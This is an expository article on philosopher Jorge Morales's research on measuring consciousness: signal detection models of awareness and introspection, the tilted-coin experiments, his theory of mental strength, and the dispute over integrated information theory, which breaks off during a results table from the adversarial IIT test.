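# Jorge Morales on measuring consciousness and the dispute over integrated information theory

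## Measuring awareness: confidence, matched performance and tilted coins, 2015–2022

Jorge Morales is a philosopher and cognitive scientist at Northeastern University in Boston. He studies how researchers can measure conscious experience and how far they can trust what people say about their own minds. He received his doctorate from Columbia University in 2018. His later theory of mental strength, the felt intensity that he thinks all experiences share, grew out of his thesis. After postdoctoral work at Johns Hopkins University, he joined Northeastern's psychology department in autumn 2021, with a second appointment in philosophy (Zambrano, 2021, *Meet our new COS Faculty*). PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, lists him as an assistant professor.

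### Why the science depends on reports

Scanners and electrodes record brain activity, but no instrument measures experience directly. To learn which activity goes with consciously seeing a stimulus, researchers have to sort an experiment's trials by whether the subject saw it. They rely on reports, which are whatever subjects say or signal about their own experience. A difference in brain activity between the two sets of trials is a candidate for the neural correlates of consciousness, the activity that goes with having an experience rather than merely processing a stimulus.

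Some researchers avoid relying on subjective reports and instead treat chance-level performance as the sign of unawareness. If subjects cannot tell a square from a diamond better than chance, these researchers conclude that they did not see the shape. Morales, Chiang and Lau (2015), in *Controlling for performance capacity confounds in neuroimaging studies of conscious awareness*, rejected this approach. They argued that failing to tell a stimulus from noise is not the same as having no experience of it, and they took subjective reports to be the valid measure. The senior author, Hakwan Lau, was a neuroscientist at the University of California, Los Angeles. In 2023, he and Morales signed a public letter calling a rival account of consciousness pseudoscience.

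Higher-order theories hold that a perception is conscious when the brain also represents itself as having that perception. Global workspace theories hold that a perception is conscious when the brain broadcasts its content widely enough for memory, reasoning, speech and action to use it. Supporters of both usually give an important role to the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead, while their opponents emphasize the sensory areas further back. Much therefore depends on whether prefrontal activity in a "seen" trial reflects the conscious perception itself or something that accompanies it.

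### Signal detection theory

Morales uses signal detection theory throughout, a model of judgement in which the subject compares a noisy internal response with a threshold. Suppose an experimenter shows a subject 100 faint patches and 100 blank screens in random order and asks each time whether a patch was there. Because the nervous system is noisy, even a blank screen produces some internal response. Over many trials, the responses to blanks form a bell curve, and the responses to patches form a second, overlapping bell curve with the same width but a higher average. The subject says "yes" whenever the response exceeds the threshold, which is called the criterion.

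Two numbers describe the result. The hit rate is the share of patches that get a "yes", and the false-alarm rate is the share of blanks that do. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in units of their standard deviation, and it follows from the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. With 84% hits and 16% false alarms, the z values are about 1 and −1, so d′ is about 2, and the criterion lies exactly halfway between the peaks. If the subject then says "yes" more readily, so that hits rise to 93% and false alarms to 31%, the z values become about 1.5 and −0.5, and d′ is still about 2. Only the criterion has moved, down by half a standard deviation.

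| | Neutral criterion | Looser criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 84% | 93% |
| False-alarm rate | 16% | 31% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | about 2 | about 2 |
| "Yes" answers in 200 trials | 100 | 124 |
| Correct answers | 84% | 81% |

The subject now reports seeing a patch 24 more times than before, although neither their eyesight nor the stimuli have changed. Raw accuracy falls slightly, which is why researchers prefer d′ to the percentage of correct answers.

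Morales and colleagues extended the model from detection to awareness. In their version, a subject first decides which of two stimuli appeared, using one criterion in the middle, and then calls the trial "aware" only if the internal response lies beyond a further criterion on either side. The same stimulus, producing the same internal response in the same person, can count as seen on one occasion and unseen on another if the awareness criterion has moved. This usefully separates awareness ratings from performance. But a criterion can move because things look different to the subject or because the subject has become more willing to say "seen", and the model alone gives no way to tell which has happened.

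### The performance confound

People usually do better at a task when they report seeing the stimulus. A difference in brain activity between "seen" and "unseen" trials may therefore reflect either awareness or the stronger signal that made their answers more accurate. This is the performance confound, a difference in task accuracy that can be mistaken for a difference in awareness.

The 2015 paper examines an attempt to remove it. In 2009, Dominique Lamy, Moti Salti and Yair Bar-Haim recorded electrical activity from the scalp while people looked for a small square of more steeply tilted lines within a large grid of tilted lines. The square appeared in one of four quadrants, and a masking pattern soon replaced it. Subjects named the quadrant and then said whether they had been aware of the square or were guessing. Lamy and her colleagues compared only trials with correct answers, so accuracy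 was perfect in both the aware and the guessing trials. They found a larger positive wave between roughly 300 and 650 milliseconds when subjects reported awareness.

But with four quadrants, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, so some of the "unaware but correct" trials were lucky guesses. The team estimated how many, assumed that the brain responded on those trials as it did on unaware trials with wrong answers, and subtracted that response. The difference remained after this correction. Stanislas Dehaene, the best-known advocate of the global workspace theory, called the achievement a "remarkable feat".

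Morales and colleagues objected to the assumption about lucky guesses, which makes sense only if a stimulus is either processed or not, with a sharp threshold between. On such a high-threshold model, nobody could be aware of the target and still name the wrong quadrant, yet such trials made up 11% of the total at short exposures and 3.9% at long ones. Sneezes, blinks and slips of the finger account for 1% at most. Older evidence also counts against the model. When an experimenter gets a subject to adopt a range of criteria and plots hits against false alarms, a high-threshold model predicts a straight line, while signal detection theory predicts a bowed curve. In vision, the data nearly always follow a bowed curve.

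They then simulated 10,000 trials. They gave each trial an artificial brain wave whose height followed the strength of the internal response, and added a late bump to the "aware" trials to represent the signature of awareness. A good correction should remove everything except the bump. Lamy's correction barely changed the result and left much of the early wave. Morales and colleagues instead proposed scaling up the average "unaware" wave by the ratio of the mean internal responses before subtracting it, which left mainly the bump. The pattern held when they set d′ to 0.5 or 2 instead of 1, and when they made the awareness criteria very strict or very lax.

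The simulation is convincing evidence against Lamy's method but much less convincing as support for the replacement, which, as the authors concede, rests on the same assumptions that generated the artificial data. Little is known about how scalp recordings relate to internal responses, and both corrections fail if awareness changes neural activity in a nonlinear way. The authors recommend avoiding such corrections altogether and finding conditions in which accuracy is equal but reported awareness differs.

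Lau had done this earlier with metacontrast masking, in which a second shape closely surrounds the first and makes it harder to see. At two different delays between shape and mask, subjects identified the shape equally well but reported seeing it more often at one delay than at the other. The prefrontal cortex was more active in the condition with more "seen" reports. The result is a proof of concept, but the two conditions differed by only about 10% in "seen" trials, and the method works with only one special kind of stimulus. Another experiment matched accuracy between the sighted and blind sides of a single patient's visual field by using a fainter stimulus on the sighted side. The stimuli therefore differed physically, and such patients are very rare.

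### What the prefrontal cortex is doing

Morales and Lau think the confound affects where researchers locate the correlates of consciousness. Studies that failed to remove it had linked awareness to activity across much of the brain, including visual areas. Activity in some of those areas rises with the strength of the internal response anyway, so part of the spread may reflect differences in performance. In 2015 they argued only that, with a proper correction, the same findings might fit the view that awareness goes with specific activity outside the visual cortex. In a 2020 handbook chapter, which PhilPeople lists as *The Neural Correlates of Consciousness*, they compared the leading theories by what each predicts about the prefrontal cortex during visual experience. The comparison covered brain regions but not the wiring of neurons.

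Opponents of prefrontal theories object that prefrontal activity may reflect reporting an experience rather than the experience itself. To report an experience, someone has to hold it in mind, choose an answer and prepare a movement, all known functions of the prefrontal cortex. Matching accuracy does not answer this objection. In *Minority Reports: Consciousness and the Prefrontal Cortex* (2020), Matthias Michel and Morales defended the prefrontal theories by arguing that the requirement to report does not satisfactorily explain the difference in activity between conscious and unconscious trials. One reason is that subjects in the usual experiment press a key to say "not seen" just as they do to say "seen", so the demand to report is the same in both conditions and cannot produce the difference between them.

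This answers the simple form of the objection but not a subtler one. A subject who has seen something has more to keep in memory and think about than one who has not, even if both press a key. The 2015 paper had already listed working memory, response preparation and other processing after perception among the things that a comparison of aware and unaware trials might pick up by mistake.

### Confidence as a measure

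Researchers can also measure awareness indirectly, by having subjects rate how likely their answer is to be correct. David Rosenthal, the philosopher most closely associated with higher-order theories, rejects such confidence ratings as a measure of consciousness. He thinks it is better to ask subjects directly whether they perceived something, or how visible it was. His view is easy to support with examples. A person who has learned that her hunches are usually right may be confident without having seen anything, and a person who plainly sees a blurred letter may have no idea which letter it is.

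Morales and Lau replied in *Confidence Tracks Consciousness*, a chapter in a 2022 volume on Rosenthal's work. Their claim that confidence tracks consciousness is weaker than the claim that the two are identical. Morales and colleagues had already granted that confidence and awareness ratings may differ in subtle ways, but they pointed out that signal detection theory treats both as ratings that depend on where the internal response falls relative to a set of criteria. Confidence also has a practical advantage because an experimenter can check it against whether the answer was right, while no comparable check exists for a statement that something looked vivid.

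A later project of Morales's, listed on PhilPeople, concerns experiments in which confidence differs while perceptual sensitivity is held equal. Confidence is therefore not the same thing as accuracy, and using it to measure awareness need not bring back the performance confound. These experiments cannot settle Rosenthal's complaint that confidence does not always match experience. Confidence can still be a serviceable measure if such mismatches are rare in the laboratory, but researchers can only learn how rare they are by collecting ratings of both confidence and experience.

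### The tilted coins

At Johns Hopkins, Morales tried a different method, which didn't require anyone to describe an experience. When a round coin is tilted away from you, its outline projects an ellipse, which researchers call its perspectival shape. Philosophers since John Locke have disagreed about whether the coin then looks elliptical. Locke thought we see a flat shape and infer the round object behind it. Eric Schwitzgebel, looking at a penny, reported that it seemed "not elliptical at all, in any sense". Others hold that it looks both round and elliptical. They had all relied mainly on introspection and reached incompatible answers.

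In 2020, Morales, Axel Bax and Chaz Firestone published a study that tested the question with a search task. Morales and Firestone describe it in *Philosophy of Perception in the Psychologist's Laboratory* (2023). Subjects saw two coins on numbered pedestals, one a true ellipse and the other a true circle, and pressed a key for the pedestal with the ellipse as fast as possible. On some trials the circle faced the subject, and on others it was tilted so that it projected an ellipse. A red square is harder to find among red triangles than among blue ones because the red shapes look partly alike. If a tilted circle likewise looks elliptical in some sense, it should make the ellipse harder to find.

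The tilted coin slowed subjects by roughly 50 to 70 milliseconds, according to figures the study's critics cite. Subjects usually took a little over half a second to answer and were right about 97% of the time, so they were not simply mistaking circles for ellipses. In the university's announcement, which Neuroscience News carried as *'Philosophy experiment' tests our ability to see the world as it is*, Firestone said the team had expected objectivity to overwhelm any effect of perspective.

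The nine experiments differed mainly in which explanations they ruled out. One varied the height and width of the coins independently of their shape, and another looked at rotation, unfamiliar views, shine and the visibility of the rim. Moving coins, which give extra cues to their real shape, produced the same slowing, and so did squares and trapezoids. In the sixth experiment, subjects looked at the coins for a full second before learning which key went with which coin, long enough for the visual system to work out the shapes in three dimensions. For the last experiments, the team used real, laser-cut coins and left them in front of subjects for nearly half an hour. In the ninth, subjects were right on 97.2% of trials with a tilted circle and 98.4% with a face-on one, but the slowing still remained.

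### Two lines of criticism

The vision scientist Johannes Burge and the philosopher Tyler Burge criticized the work in 2022, and Morales and Firestone answered them point by point in *Empirical Evidence for Perspectival Similarity*. The Burges had noticed that subjects were less accurate with tilted coins as well as slower, and thought this undermined the result. The lower accuracy in fact supports it, because a more confusable pair should produce answers that are both slower and worse. If subjects had been slower but more accurate, they might simply have been trading speed for accuracy. The Burges also objected that tilting a coin changes its shading and exposes its rim. But these changes give subjects extra ways to tell the coins apart, which should make the search easier, and it got harder.

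Their remaining empirical objection is stronger, as Morales and Firestone acknowledge. When both coins project ellipses, subjects must rely on shading, edges and other cues to true shape. If these cues are less reliable, subjects may be slower only because the tilted coin's real shape takes longer to recover, without any shared appearance being involved. The one-second delay and the real coins are the main evidence against this. After the researcher Paul Linton raised a related worry, the team ran a tenth experiment, using real coins at a viewing distance that earlier work had found best for judging shape with two eyes, and the slowing appeared again. Morales and Firestone call the results highly suggestive but don't claim that they settle the matter, which seems right.

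Part of the dispute was about words. The Burges read the 2020 paper as introducing a new entity between the object and the retina. Morales and Firestone deny holding that view. Cheng, Lin and Wu agree with them in *Perspectival Shapes Are Viewpoint-Dependent Relational Properties*, arguing that a perspectival shape is a property a coin has relative to a viewer, and that the Burges accept such properties under another name. The Burges themselves write that people are commonly aware of an elliptical shape when they look at a rotated plate.

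Henke and Weksler (2023), in *(Un)conscious Perspectival Shape and Attention Guidance in Visual Search*, accept nearly everything that the Burges dispute and reject only the inference from a slower search to a conscious appearance. Before a person inspects objects one by one, the visual system scans the whole scene in parallel and picks out likely candidates. If that scan works on flat outlines, a person looking for an ellipse will have two candidates when the circle is tilted and one when it faces forward. Checking the extra candidate takes time, so the search would be slower even if the tilted coin didn't look elliptical to anyone.

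They support this with experiments in which another image masked a cue, so that subjects never consciously saw it. The cue still sped or slowed a later search, but only when it was relevant to what the subject was looking for. They also cite a study of colour search showing that the difficulty of a search does not depend only on how alike things look. Subjects found pale red among red and white items much faster than other pale colours among their own stronger versions, although they had rated all the pairs as equally similar.

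Assaf Weksler put an early version of this argument to Morales in 2021, in the online discussion of Morales's essay *Philosophy of Perception in the Laboratory*. Morales replied that unconscious effects tend to be small and hard to measure while his were robust, that subjects had seconds or even minutes to look, and that conscious similarity was the best explanation, though not a proven one. The point about size has not held up well, because Henke and Weksler cite a masked-cue experiment with an effect of around 70 milliseconds, as large as the coin effect. Long viewing does not settle the question either, because the early visual system keeps processing a coin for as long as it stays in view. In the delay experiment, the slowing shrank to 16 milliseconds by Weksler's figure. Subjects had presumably found the ellipse well before they were allowed to answer, so it is hard to say what the remaining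 difference measures.

The coin experiments show that the mind retains an object's perspectival shape after working out its true shape, and that this affects what people do. Jonathan Cohen, the philosopher who commented on Morales's essay, accepted this but did not take a position on whether the perspectival shape is part of experience, since a reaction time includes every step from seeing the coin to pressing the key. Henke and Weksler suggest investigating this by showing the tilted coin so briefly, or masking it so well, that subjects do not consciously see it. If the coin no longer slowed the search while other unseen stimuli still did, they would take that as evidence that the elliptical look is part of experience.

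## How intense an experience is and how well people can report it, 2018–2024

Most people would say that some of their experiences are stronger than others, but sorting trials into "seen" and "unseen" leaves this out. Morales made these differences the subject of his doctoral thesis, *The Strength of the Mind* (Morales Ladrón de Guevara, 2018). He argued that all conscious experiences share one property, their felt intensity, and that this intensity largely determines how accurately people can judge what they are experiencing. Each claim later became a separate paper. The other half of the thesis contains his work with Lau on the performance confound and the prefrontal cortex.

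### One scale of intensity

Morales (2023), in *Mental strength*, starts with the example of a stubbed toe. At first the pain crowds out everything else. A few seconds later it is still sharp, unpleasant and in the same toe, but it has weakened, and the person remembers being late for work. Morales says the pain's mental strength has changed, meaning how intense it feels and how much of the stream of consciousness it takes up at that moment. He thinks that mental images and perceptions also have mental strength, and that moods and emotions probably do too. David Hume similarly sorted mental states by their "force and liveliness" in 1739. The thesis extended the claim to thoughts and desires, but the 2023 paper takes no position on them, because philosophers disagree about whether thinking feels like anything.

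Morales takes mental strength to be a magnitude, a property whose degrees can be put in order. He compares it to temperature. Of any two objects, even a cup of tea and an iron bar, either one is hotter or they are equally hot. Lengths can be added together as well as ordered, so one object can be twice as long as another. Morales thinks a toothache can be stronger than a headache but probably not, in any meaningful sense, twice as strong.

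The overall strength of an experience depends on several ingredients. For pain, they are its sensory intensity, how unpleasant it is and what the person takes it to mean. One can change without the others. People with pain asymbolia, a rare condition, feel how hard someone is pricking them but don't mind it. In a 1979 experiment, dental patients who had taken the painkiller fentanyl rated electrical stimulation of a nerve as less intense than before but just as unpleasant. For mental images, the ingredients include brightness, clarity, detail, stability and the feeling that the object is really there. None of these is the same as strength, since some people can vividly imagine a dim candle. Morales doesn't think overall strength has to be a simple sum of the ingredients.

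### Attention, content and the separate senses

Morales argues that mental strength isn't just attention, because attending is something a person does and strength is a property of the experience. Attention also usually follows strength, as when people attend to a toe because it hurts. People report less pain when a demanding task distracts them and more when they concentrate on the pain, but full attention doesn't make a slight ache excruciating, and distraction rarely gets rid of an excruciating one. He also distinguishes strength from salience, which is how much a thing stands out from its surroundings. No dot stands out on a polka-dot dress, yet someone looking at the dress experiences every dot with some strength.

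Representationalists are harder to answer. They hold that two experiences with the same content feel the same, so a pain feels strong because it represents severe damage to the body. They can explain the effect of distraction by saying that a distracted person represents the damage less accurately. Morales objects that such errors should occur in both directions. If the true damage is 5 on some scale, a distracted person might represent it as 3, but should sometimes represent it as 7 and feel more pain. Distraction generally reduces pain, however, and he thinks it would be ad hoc to assume a bias in one direction.

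The argument works if distraction only adds noise to the representation, but less well if distraction turns the representation down. Morales cites experiments in which attention typically shifts appearance in one direction, making things look brighter or larger, and he suggests that this too is a change in mental strength. That is hard to accept for size, because if a shape looks larger, the obvious description is that the experience represents a larger shape.

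Morales has a simpler argument against tying intensity to the separate senses. Colour belongs only to vision and pitch only to hearing, and seeing red rather than green does not affect a person's ability to hear a particular note. But an intense experience of one kind can affect experiences of another. A bad enough pain can make someone oblivious to what is in front of them, and a person lost in a daydream may not notice their surroundings. Morales calls this "blinding", and it is his main evidence that intensity is a single magnitude rather than a separate one for each sense.

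### Comparing a faint ache with a vivid image

If there is only one magnitude of strength, a faint toothache must be stronger than, weaker than or exactly as strong as a vivid image of one's childhood home. Morales's example ranks two pains, which is the easy case. It seems natural to call the image stronger when someone is so absorbed in it that they forget the tooth, but if they notice both, it is much less clear what it means to ask which is stronger.

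Comparing the intensity of different kinds of experience may be meaningless. One knife can be sharper than another, and so can one musical note, but nobody can say whether a knife is sharper than a note. "Intense" may likewise refer to several different properties. The fentanyl result makes this more plausible, because even pain seems to have at least two quantities that can change independently. Morales notes that Peter Fazekas, who has written about the same sort of complex experience, reaches different conclusions.

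Morales answers by pointing to blinding, in which an increase in the strength of one experience reduces the strength of another. He argues that this would be harder to explain if the strength of pains were of a different nature from the strength of visual experiences. But things can interfere with each other without sharing a quantity. Heat and noise can both keep a person awake, and it doesn't follow that they are amounts of the same thing. Competition for limited processing would also explain blinding. Load theory, which Morales cites in support, was built on that idea. According to this theory, people fail to notice irrelevant objects when a visual task gives them many things to perceive. Morales redescribes the busy task as a strong experience that weakens the others, but the experimental results can be explained without this.

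The thesis compares an experience's mental strength to a building's height, and its place in the stream of consciousness to the building's prominence. The Flatiron Building once dominated the New York skyline, but it lost its prominence as taller buildings went up around it, even though its height stayed the same. We can fairly easily compare the prominence of an ache and an image by asking which is taking up more of someone's mind. But prominence doesn't depend only on height, since a low building with a golden dome can be prominent too. Morales needs the ache and the image to have mental strength in common, and evidence about their prominence can't establish that.

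Brain evidence might help, and Morales's thesis discusses some. In a 2003 experiment, Robert Coghill and colleagues applied the same 49°C heat to people who rated it as very painful and people who rated it as mild. Activity in the somatosensory cortex and part of the anterior cingulate cortex differed between the groups, while activity in the thalamus did not. Morales tentatively suggested that the first two areas encode how strong the pain feels. He also allowed that the brain may implement strength differently in different senses, which would fit the objection at least as well as it fits his theory. The 2023 paper omits this discussion.

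The idea that mental images and pains share a single magnitude leads to a new prediction. Trying to picture something can distract a person from pain. People with aphantasia, who cannot form mental images, should get less relief from trying than vivid imagers who make the same effort, because they have no image to compete with the pain. A difference between the groups would show that effort and attention don't fully explain the relief. It still wouldn't show that the image and the pain share a quantity, so the main argument for a single magnitude is its simplicity.

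### A model of introspection

Morales's account of introspection requires only that experiences of a given kind vary in intensity, which hardly anyone denies. In *Introspection Is Signal Detection*, a paper for the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* that he dates to 2021, he defines introspection as focusing attention on one's current experiences to make judgements about them. He assumes that, like vision or memory, it is an ordinary capacity that works well in some conditions and badly in others. He calls the resulting model introspective signal detection theory (iSDT).

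Suppose a patient asks herself whether her tooth still hurts. Her experience has a certain mental strength, and attending to it produces an internal response. A stronger pain usually produces a stronger response, but noise makes the response vary, as it does in vision, so the responses with and without pain form two overlapping bell curves. Stronger pain increases d′, the distance between the curves relative to their width. She judges that she is in pain if the response exceeds her criterion, and further criteria on either side of it determine whether she is confident.

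Morales gives no figures and says he is borrowing the theory's insights, not its strict mathematics, so the numbers below are only an illustration. They assume that the patient asks herself the question equally often with and without pain, and that the looser criterion is half a standard deviation below the neutral one.

| | Strong pain (d′ = 3) | Faint pain (d′ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral criterion** | | |
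| Notices the pain when there is one | 93% | 60% |
| Reports pain when there is none | 7% | 40% |
| Correct judgements | 93% | 60% |
| **Looser criterion** | | |
| Notices the pain when there is one | 98% | 77% |
| Reports pain when there is none | 16% | 60% |
| Correct judgements | 91% | 59% |

When a pain is faint, she does only a little better than chance. If she loosens the criterion, she notices many more faint pains, but she also reports many more that aren't there.

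Morales describes similar cases. A patient with a violent toothache knows she is in pain and finds the dentist's question odd. An hour after taking strong painkillers, she still has a slight pain but sincerely judges that it has gone. In another version, the pain is identical, but she knows from earlier toothaches that they take hours to fade. She therefore lowers her criterion and correctly judges that she is still in pain, though without much confidence. In another case, a frightened patient under local anaesthetic yelps and reports intense pain before the dentist has touched him. Morales suggests that fear and the vibration of the instruments may have raised the internal response, or that fear may have lowered the criterion so far that almost any response counts as pain.

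A third explanation is that the patient was in pain. Morales considers this close to impossible, since patients whose dental nerves have been removed sometimes react the same way. But he also points out in the same paper that people can feel intense pain in a limb they have lost, so a missing nerve doesn't prove that a patient can't feel pain in a tooth. The case illustrates what the model allows, but it isn't evidence that such mistakes happen.

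### Trusting introspection and doubting it

Philosophers have disagreed for centuries about how reliable introspection is. René Descartes thought that he might be dreaming the light and the heat but could not be wrong that he seemed to see and feel them. Brie Gertler has defended a modern version of this view, in which a person attends to a throbbing headache and thinks "it is thus". On her account, the sensation itself fixes what the thought is about, so the thought cannot be wrong. Schwitzgebel argued in 2008 that people make "gross, enduring mistakes" about even the basic features of their current experience.

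Morales thinks each side has generalized from examples that favour its own view. Those who trust introspection cite severe pain and patches of bright red, where d′ is high, while sceptics cite hazy mental images and the edges of the visual field, where it is low. Schwitzgebel had already complained that relying on vivid pains and colours "rigs the game". Morales agrees but thinks relying on the difficult cases is no better. His model puts both kinds of example on one scale and requires reliability to be stated for a particular kind of experience in particular conditions.

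He uses the same point against Sydney Shoemaker, who argued that a rational person in pain will necessarily believe they are in pain. Morales replies that this is reasonable to expect when the pain is extreme, but not when it is very faint. He also cites patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex who did a visual task normally but were about half as good as other people at judging their own performance. This is evidence about confidence, so it bears on introspection only if confidence is a good stand-in for experience, which Rosenthal denies. Morales says that ratings of confidence and ratings of experience give virtually identical results in practice.

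The model is a sensible correction to both extremes, but it doesn't establish how much of ordinary experience is strong enough to be easy to introspect. A sceptic who thinks most of it is faint and fleeting could accept the whole model and still conclude that introspection is mostly unreliable.

How well people can report an experience doesn't depend only on its strength. A tilted penny in good light gives a clear and strong visual experience, yet philosophers who look at one still disagree about whether it appears elliptical. Signal detection theory allows for this, because two strong signals can be hard to tell apart if they are alike. Morales says that the model covers telling a throbbing pain from a stabbing one as well as detecting pain. But telling two experiences apart depends on how similar they are, and in his papers he discusses similarity much less than intensity.

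### The missing outside check

In a vision experiment, the researcher knows whether there was a patch on the screen and can count hits and false alarms. But only a patient has access to her own pain. If she says it has gone, an observer can't tell whether it stopped or she failed to notice it, so nobody can calculate a d′ for her introspection in the usual way. Mckilliam (2025) describes sceptics who go further and conclude that the privacy of experience and the complexity of introspection make errors undetectable in practice or even in principle.

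People feel that they see colour and detail at the edges of their visual field, although they are poor at telling colours apart there. Morales favours the view that their peripheral experience is rich and that they introspect it correctly, but that the experience misrepresents the world. Another view could be that the experience is as poor as their peripheral eyesight and that people misjudge it. Both accounts predict the same reports and mistakes.

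Morales gives his fullest reply in the thesis. He argues that people also have no access to an object's true length except through measurement, but repeated measurements in different conditions improve the estimate and show how reliable the ruler is. He proposes doing the same with pain. An experimenter applies a fixed, painful heat to one leg and an electric shock to the other, and the subject turns a knob until the shock hurts as much as the heat. The two pains feel different, so the subject has to compare their intensity and ignore their other qualities. Morales adapted the idea from visual tasks discussed by the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta.

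Subjects would do this tens or perhaps hundreds of times, with the heat set at either 75% or 25% of the range they can tolerate. If stronger pains are easier to introspect, the knob settings should vary less at 75% than at 25%.

However, a positive result would be difficult to interpret. Settings can be consistent without being accurate, just as a ruler with the wrong markings gives the same wrong length every time. Some of the variation could also come from the pain itself, which may differ from trial to trial even when the heat stays the same.

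Morales says in a footnote that the pain of a shock rises much faster than the current, which creates a more specific problem. At the strong end, a small turn of the knob would change the pain a lot, so the settings would bunch together even if introspection were no better there. Morales thinks that matching one shock against another demands little introspection, so having subjects do this at both levels would show how much of the bunching comes from the knob.

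He presented the experiment as a sketch, and neither of the later papers reports results from it. Other researchers have worked on questions where people's reports can be checked independently. *Biological Stress Reactivity and Introspective Sensitivity* describes studies in which experimenters time people's decisions and ask them to estimate how long they took.

Another paper, *People confabulate with high confidence when their decisions are supported by weak internal variables*, comes closer to the model. It divides the strength of the internal evidence behind each decision by its variance, which gives something like a signal-to-noise ratio. It proposes that when this evidence is weak and noisy, external cues dominate what people report about themselves. That fits Morales's general picture, but it concerns decisions, not how intense an experience feels. It also suggests that people with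 a weak signal may take their answer from external cues instead of guessing around a criterion.

That possibility is an old worry about introspection. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people typically lack introspective access to the processes behind their judgements. According to *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, a central challenge for any experiment on introspection is to show that accurate reports come from access to a mental process and not from inference or a theory about how minds work. Morales's experienced dental patient is hard to classify because she judges correctly that she is still in pain, but partly because she knows how long painkillers take to work.

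Krzysztof Dołęga, a philosopher at the Université libre de Bruxelles, found a similar ambiguity in the model as a whole. In *Models of introspection vs introspective devices*, he assessed it using François Kammerer and Keith Frankish's framework for comparing theories of introspection, which asks, among other things, how directly introspection is connected to the states it describes. Introspection looks direct if the internal response is the important part of iSDT, because the experience itself drives the judgement, but indirect if the criterion is, because researchers generally regard setting a criterion as a kind of inference. Dołęga concludes that several different mechanisms could fit the model. He doesn't consider this an outright flaw, since nobody knows which account of introspection is right. He also points out that Morales never explains how people set their confidence criteria.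 Morales placed them close to the detection criterion to reflect the common intuition that introspection is unlikely to be badly wrong most of the time. Most judgements come out confident because of that placement, not because of anything in the model itself.

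## The dispute over integrated information theory, 2023–2026

The lack of an outside check on people's reports also makes theories of consciousness hard to test. The most public dispute over this problem concerns integrated information theory (IIT), which holds that consciousness is integrated information, a property of a system's physical causal structure. Giulio Tononi, a professor of psychiatry at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, published the first version in 2004, and the neuroscientist Christof Koch became one of its most prominent advocates. In September 2023, Morales was one of 124 people who signed a letter calling IIT pseudoscience.

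### From experience to Φ

IIT starts from experience and works back to the physical world. Tononi and his colleagues list six axioms, which are properties they think every experience has. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues explain them in *Integrated information theory* (2026). An experience exists, and it exists for itself, whether or not anyone observes it from outside. It is specific (this experience and no other), unified (a single whole) and definite (with these contents, no more and no fewer). It also has a structure, so a person can pick out a piano, a book and a patch of blue within it.

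The theorists then ask what a physical system must be like to have these properties. A unified experience, for example, requires a system that would lose some of its causal structure if divided. Φ (phi) measures how much a system's causal structure exceeds that of its separate parts.

A simplified early version of the measure can be illustrated with two units, each on or off, that copy each other's last state at every step. The pair has four possible joint states, which the calculation treats as equally likely beforehand. If the first unit is now on and the second is off, then one step ago the first was off and the second was on. The pair's present state identifies one of four possible past states, which is 2 bits of information. But each unit's present state depends only on the other unit's past, so by itself it carries no information about that unit's own past. Cutting the two apart therefore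 loses all 2 bits.

If each unit instead copies its own previous state, the pair still carries 2 bits of information about its past, but each unit carries 1 of those bits on its own, so dividing the pair loses no information.

| | Units copy each other | Each unit copies itself |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pair, about its joint past | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| First unit, about its own past | 0 bits | 1 bit |
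| Second unit, about its own past | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Lost by cutting them apart | 2 bits | 0 bits |

The current version, IIT 4.0, is much more complicated. Its calculation covers the future as well as the past, every way of cutting the system, and every scale at which its parts could be defined. It first determines which patches of matter are conscious, counting a patch only if it is more integrated than every other patch that overlaps it. The relations among the parts of a conscious patch make up its cause-effect structure, which IIT identifies with what the experience is like. Φ, the amount of consciousness, is the sum of the integrated information in this structure.

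### Inactive grids and ordinary computers

Even if both units in the example are off, their present state shows that both were off one step earlier, out of four possibilities, and cutting them apart still loses 2 bits. Under IIT, what the parts of a system could do to one another counts even when they are doing nothing. In 2014, Scott Aaronson used this to criticize the theory. In a flat grid of logic gates, each connected to its neighbours, Φ increases without limit as the grid grows, even if every gate is inactive.

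Barrett and colleagues reply that such a grid would have only an unchanging experience of empty space, with no sense of time. They propose describing consciousness by several quantities, including how much its contents vary and how complex they are, and the grid would score highly only on average Φ. This makes the result less strange by giving Φ a smaller role, but IIT officially treats Φ as the quantity of consciousness.

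The theory implies the opposite for an ordinary computer. Under IIT, consciousness depends only on how a system's physical parts affect one another, and a program changes what a computer does without rewiring its circuits. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), the machine as a whole would probably divide into many parts without any meaningful causal structure, whatever software it ran. Even a perfect digital simulation of a human brain would therefore not be conscious, a conclusion that *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) disputes. But IIT does not require biology, so a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to that of a natural one would be conscious in the same sense as a person.

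### Testing IIT against the global workspace

In an adversarial collaboration, supporters of rival theories agree beforehand on an experiment and on which results would count against each theory. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues reported one such test in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (*Nature*, 2025). Tononi and Koch represented IIT, and Stanislas Dehaene represented the global workspace theory, which emphasizes the prefrontal cortex. Neutral researchers collected and analysed the data.

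All 256 participants did the same task. 120 lay in an fMRI scanner, 102 had their brains' magnetic fields recorded, and 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside the skull. They saw faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and watched for two particular targets in each block. The team concentrated on images irrelevant to the task, to separate seeing from deciding and responding.

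| | IIT | Global workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the content of experience? | Predicted mainly the back of the cortex. The team could read both category and orientation there. | Predicted the prefrontal cortex as well. The team could read category there but generally not orientation. |
| What happens while an image stays in view? | Predicted activity lasting as long as the image. 25 of 657 electrodes at the back showed it. | Predicted bursts when the image appears and disappears. None of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed both. |
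| Which areas synchronize? | Predicted lasting synchrony between early visual areas and areas for faces or objects. The synchrony was brief. | Predicted brief synchrony between those face or object areas and the prefrontal cortex. The planned analysis did not support it, but an exploratory one did. |

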